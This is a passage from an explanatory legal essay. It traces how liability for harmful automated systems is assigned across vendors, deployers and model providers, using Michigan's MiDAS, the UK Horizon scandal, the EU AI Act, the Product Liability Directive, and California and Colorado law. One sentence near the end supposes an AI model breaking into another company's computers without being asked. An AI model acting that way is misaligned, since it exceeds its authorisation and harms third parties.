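Holding a vendor to constitutional duties need not release the agency from liability, and the vendor's duty could be limited to defects that a competent vendor should recognise. This would help address the concern that it may be unfair to hold a vendor responsible for a policy that elected officials chose. FAST did not need to settle difficult legal questions to recognise that a missing reply does not prove an intention to deceive.

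The proposal would also not cover many errors, since a wrong decision after a fair hearing may not violate any constitutional right. Lawson dismissed one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, because agency staff had handled his case and the agency had sent him adequate questionnaires before MiDAS existed. On balance, Crawford and Schultz's idea suits companies that help design how a state takes away someone's money or benefits, but it would reach too far if it applied to every product that influences an official.

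### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon was accounting software that recorded sales and cash in UK Post Office branches. The British company ICL built it, and ICL's owner, Fujitsu, later ran it for the Post Office. Horizon did not use machine learning, but it is comparable to MiDAS because a public body used a supplier's software to accuse people of dishonesty, and the accused could not inspect the evidence.

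Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most Post Office branches. From 1999, the Post Office generally demanded that they make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence.

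For years the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely. Fujitsu employees gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that one of these witnesses had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew about.

In 2019, 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, won a High Court ruling that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the branch's knowledge. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000, often far less than they had lost. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous.

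A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate. At least thirteen people may have killed themselves as a result. Williams also criticised the Post Office and its advisers for being needlessly adversarial over compensation.

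By that summer the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion, mostly public money. Fujitsu's European head had told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute, but it had not agreed on a sum. Police were investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. They had identified suspects but charged nobody, and did not expect charging decisions before the inquiry's final report.

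### Which problem each case shows

Neither case is a responsibility void. In Michigan, people chose to treat a failure to reply as fraud, and others kept using the rule after judges had pointed out false findings. In Britain, the Post Office continued to rely on Horizon evidence after its own lawyer's warning.

MiDAS is mostly a case in which the parties involved were known but nobody could make them answer. Some facts stayed unclear, such as who had worded the questionnaires, and in 2017 officials would not explain what had gone wrong with the old data. But the plaintiffs could name 22 defendants, and MiDAS marked a case "batch" when the computer had moved it forward automatically. The obstacles were immunity, the loss of the class action and years of argument over whether the plaintiffs could sue at all. The state eventually paid, but no court held an official or contractor liable.

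At first, a sub-postmaster whose Horizon accounts showed a £5,000 shortfall could not tell whether it came from a bug, a dishonest assistant or her own mistake. People at Fujitsu and the Post Office had information that would have helped, so this ignorance was avoidable, and some of them prolonged it. After the High Court ruled in 2019, as in Michigan, enough was public to show where the fault lay, but individuals faced few consequences.

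The British inquiry made executives, lawyers and engineers explain themselves in public, under oath, with some of the sub-postmasters they had accused in the room. Bauserman and Cahoo did not get this, because Michigan's officials answered lawyers' questions in depositions and the settlements meant that no trial followed.

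## Whether legislation settles who must answer

The people MiDAS accused and the sub-postmasters had to rely on laws not written with such systems in mind. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since passed laws that assign duties or liability along the AI supply chain. These laws use different methods, and the 57-year-old applicant would do much better under some than others. To apply the European laws, suppose the freight company is in Rotterdam and the rest of the case is unchanged.

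### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider" of a system and fewer to its deployer. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage the risks, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, make human oversight possible and write instructions for use. For hiring systems, the provider itself must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The company that trained the underlying language model has separate duties, mainly to document the model and inform those who build on it.

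The provider is usually the vendor, but a client that commissions a system can be the provider from the start. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the definition, which covers anyone who develops a system or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The vendor is therefore the provider if it sells the hiring score as its own product, but the freight company, despite writing none of the code, is the provider if it has the score built to order and presents it as its own.

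The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, including to people's rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

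The freight company let rejections go out unread, so it would probably have broken the oversight duty. The duty to stop using the system is less useful here, because a company that never counts whom it rejects may never have reason to suspect a problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this as a general weakness of regulation, because careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while minimal monitoring lets a company plead ignorance. The Act requires deployers to monitor, but on the basis of the provider's instructions, and this vendor had not thought about age.

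Amendments passed in 2026 allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but do not require them to check for it. The freight company never needed this permission to process data on age, because EU law does not treat age as a specially protected category of data.

The applicant would receive no money, even for a serious breach. She could complain to the authority and ask the freight company to explain the system's part in its decision, but any fine would go to the state.

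### When a client becomes the provider

A deployer can also take over the provider's duties later. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects whether the system complies with the Act.

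| What the client does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Renames the vendor's hiring system as its own | Yes, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Raises the cut-off from 60 to 75 | Probably not, if the vendor's assessment covered 75 |
| Retrains the model on its own recent hires | Probably, unless the vendor planned for this |
| Uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants | Yes, because the new purpose is high-risk |

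Under the second row, a vendor may benefit from assessing fewer cut-offs. If it assesses its system at every cut-off, it remains the provider whichever one the client picks, but if it assesses only 60, it can argue that a client who chose 75 has modified the system and taken over the provider's duties. An authority could reasonably reply that the vendor built the setting to go up to 100 and should have tested it. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on both substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

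When a client becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system but must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

That exception is hard on small clients. Suppose the bakery with twelve employees asks a chatbot to rank its applicants, and the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses. The bakery becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it cannot fulfil and no right to help from the chatbot company, which could fulfil them. The company can fairly reply that it never offered a hiring tool and should not have to support every use it has forbidden. But if it can see that thousands of small firms are ranking applicants anyway, the prohibition in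 its terms seems a poor reason to do nothing.

### Required agreements with suppliers

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The freight company's vendor would need such an agreement with the model provider, and probably with the labelling subcontractor, since the rule covers services as well as software. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

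*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened this rule. It added AI models to the list of things that require an agreement. It also made breaches of the rule, and of the original provider's duty to help, punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A small vendor that gets no reply from a large model provider can now point out that the provider also risks a fine.

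The agreement only has to cover what the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The two companies can still decide between themselves who pays if something goes wrong. The rule also doesn't require the vendor to share what it learns with the freight company, beyond what belongs in the instructions for use.

### The postponement and the exemption for older systems

None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

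Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model or type of system, so if the vendor sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new clients for years. Those clients are exempt from the deployer's duties too. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The Act would therefore eventually cover a benefits agency's fraud detector, but it might never cover the freight company's hiring system.

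The exemption is sensible in that a company that bought a lawful product should not have to replace it overnight, but it could discourage repairs. If the vendor corrected its labels and retrained the model, that might count as a significant change and bring the system under the Act, so it would be cheaper to leave the age effect alone.

### Strict liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

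The EU Product Liability Directive would help the patients in the hypothetical hospital, where an update to one company's speech software spoiled another company's sepsis estimates. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a chart summarising the rules, the maker of a defective component is liable even when someone else connected it to another product, provided the component is itself a product. The speech software is a product, so a patient could claim from the speech company. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

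When several companies are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several. Suppose a vendor builds a small firm's image module into a scan reader, the module is defective, and a patient whose tumour it missed wins €400,000. If the vendor pays, it can normally seek a contribution from the module's maker, but not if the maker was a small enterprise and the vendor gave up that right by contract. This lets a small software firm sell to a large one without risking bankruptcy over a single claim from its customer. The agreement doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the small firm directly.

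No contract can exclude or limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using the scan reader, but it could be if it had the reader designed, or if it substantially modified the reader and put it back into service.

The directive offers the rejected applicant almost nothing. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. Someone unfairly rejected by several hundred employers could have lost far more than someone with a minor injury, but the directive would cover only the injury.

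Strict liability also usually lets manufacturers escape if the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. What the vendor itself knew is irrelevant, so it could not plead that it had never thought of a test that others routinely run. A patient harmed by an effect that no known test would have detected could still go without compensation, although member states may remove this defence.

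### The state of national adoption

The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Member states had to adopt national laws by the same date, and with few exceptions those laws may not be stricter or looser than the directive.

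Many states were late to transpose the directive. Hungary had finished in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among those with draft laws by June 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted seven states that had taken only first steps by mid-2026, including France and Ireland, and five with no known progress, including Spain. Austria published a draft on 23 October and closed its consultation on 12 November, but Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that the government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

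These delays matter to anyone injured in the meantime, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. A patient in Vienna would have to rely on Austria's 1988 act, which defines a product as a movable physical thing or energy. Judges must read the act in line with the directive as far as they can, but the patient might first have to argue that software is a product.

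### What Europe lost with the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, on fault-based claims, which would have covered harms that product liability leaves out. It would have made existing national claims, including those about discrimination, easier to prove against deployers as well as vendors, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

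It would have given courts two main powers. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. Once a claimant had proved that a company broke a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to what the system did. The 57-year-old applicant could have asked for the vendor's test plan and the freight company's settings. If she then showed that nobody had overseen the rejections, the companies might have had to prove that the lack of oversight did not affect her own rejection.

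She can still rely on EU employment law, which forbids age discrimination. If she establishes facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. But those facts are hard to get. A company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer in her forties, without an interview. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer. An applicant can sometimes guess why a company rejected her, but not that a model has marked down several hundred people like her.

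Industry groups had argued that the proposal would add another layer of litigation to the AI Act and the new product rules. That complaint is reasonable for injuries, where the laws would have overlapped, but much weaker for hiring, where the product rules do not apply and the AI Act provides no compensation.

### Agency and autonomy in California

California has gone further towards making vendors answer to job applicants. Employment regulations in force since 1 October 2025 define an employer's "agent" as anyone who acts on its behalf, directly or indirectly, to perform a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants, including when an automated system does the screening. An agent also counts as an employer. The regulations build on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can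 be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees.

The definition avoids the main difficulty in Mobley's federal claims, which is whether an employer controls a vendor whose model it can't inspect. A Californian applicant only has to show that the vendor was doing the employer's job. If the freight company were in Sacramento, its vendor would almost certainly be an agent, because its system scored and rejected applicants. The model provider and the labelling subcontractor probably would not be, since neither screened anyone for the company.

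Under the same regulations, a court deciding a claim can consider whether the system was tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the company did about the results. The vendor's comparison of men and women would be little help to the company in a case about age. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years, so an applicant who learns late that something went wrong has a better chance of proving it.

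European data protection law contains a similar idea. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. By the same reasoning, a hiring score could itself be the decision, with the client's rejection letter merely following from it. The vendor could reply that, unlike a credit agency, it handles applicants' data only on its client's behalf.

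California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recounts a similar argument made earlier by the Dutch tax authority, after its scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

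AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI itself, but it does not make anyone liable who otherwise would not be. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than someone else. The freight company's vendor could not argue in a Californian court that the model had learned by itself to score long careers lower. It could still say that the client had raised the cut-off, and the client could still blame the labels.

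### Colorado and Congress

Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 that would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After objections from industry, it postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that drops the general duty of care and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, developers must give deployers information about their systems' intended uses and limits. Deployers must tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the result is unfavourable, deployers must also explain it and generally let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

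Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Someone who wants compensation for discrimination has to sue under older laws, with fault divided between developer and deployer according to what each did. But the right to ask for reconsideration might help the 57-year-old applicant more than a lawsuit would. A recruiter who read her application would see that she could do the job, and she could have an answer in weeks. The right would do less for the several hundred others, most of whom would probably accept the form letter.

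Federal law still depends mainly on civil rights statutes, and the government has become less willing to enforce part of them. Chang describes an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact claims, which need no proof of intent to discriminate. The order did not repeal the part of Title VII that lets individuals bring such claims, so applicants can still sue, but they are more likely to have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

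*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress on the most advanced AI models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and Schiff's bill would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

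That liability would fall on the model provider, which most of the other laws cover only indirectly. It suits a case in which a model working for one company breaks into another's computers without being asked to. It suits hiring less well, because the freight company's system did what the vendor had trained it to do and the model provider had no part in the labels. It might take years of litigation to settle whether a discriminatory score is an "unintended action". Developers could also object to paying for what their customers' instructions and tools had made a model do.

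### Allocation by control and knowledge

Each of these laws assigns responsibility by a fairly simple test, such as whose name is on the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* instead proposes looking at what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The company using the system would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also look at its suppliers.

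The paper's best evidence that this can work comes from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, requires them to make sure that outside suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Banks could not buy from technology suppliers otherwise, so the suppliers offered them special terms. This gave the regulator some influence over companies it does not regulate. A rule like this would do less for the bakery, because losing its business would matter little to a large supplier.

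Britain can also regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated company must assess its resilience every year and take part in tests. These requirements would protect the system against an outage at a large model provider, but they would not help a customer refused a loan because of a biased model.

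For standards such as reasonable care, the paper suggests that an AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. In the hiring case, that human has to be a competent recruiter who obeys the law. The model picked up its bias from the freight company's own recruiters, so a court that compared it with them might find it no worse.

Microsoft funded the research, and as a large supplier it has an interest in keeping the user primarily responsible. But the paper also recommends subjecting suppliers to the regulations that cover their customers and forcing them to share more information, which Microsoft might not welcome.

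### What each method leaves out

| Method | What decides who answers | Gap that remains | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties by role (EU AI Act) | Who puts their name on the system, changes it or uses it | No compensation, and many older systems stay outside | Industry: companies complete paperwork that may not make anyone safer |
| Strict liability (Product Liability Directive) | Who made the defective product or component | Discrimination and purely financial loss | Industry: courts may presume defects and causes that nobody has proved |
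| Agency (California) | Who performs the employer's function | Suppliers that take no part in hiring | Industry: vendors may answer for settings their clients chose |
| Control and knowledge (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*) | What each party did, knew and could have prevented | No fixed shares, so nobody can be sure of the answer in advance | Claimants: most of the evidence is inside the companies |

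The objection to paperwork is partly right. A regulator can easily check that the freight company's vendor wrote a risk assessment, but checking whether the assessment was any good is much harder. The vendor could have filled in every form and still left out age. However, the Act also requires the vendor to examine its data for bias, and an official who asked for the results by age would have found the gap quickly.

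According to Faegre Drinker, business groups have asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive and warn that national courts may apply them differently. They are right that a company could sometimes pay for a harm it did not cause. Without the presumptions, though, patients would have to explain how software works when even its makers find that hard. Companies also have records they can use to rebut a presumption, which patients lack.

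The vendors' objection to being treated as agents is strongest when the client chose the discriminatory rule, for example when an employer decides to reject everyone who left school before 1985. California defines an agent by the function it performs, so a vendor that merely ran that rule might still count as one. A court could avoid an unfair result by then asking whose conduct caused the discrimination. The answer depends on what each party contributed and controlled, and none of the simpler tests seems able to settle a disputed case without considering this.

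A breach of one law can also help prove a claim under another. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, a patient who shows that the maker of a scan reader skipped a required safety test may not have to prove the defect separately. A rejected job applicant in Rotterdam has no equivalent presumption. The Act's rules on hiring will specify what her vendor must test from December 2027, but if the vendor skips those tests, she will still have to build her case from whatever the companies choose to tell her.
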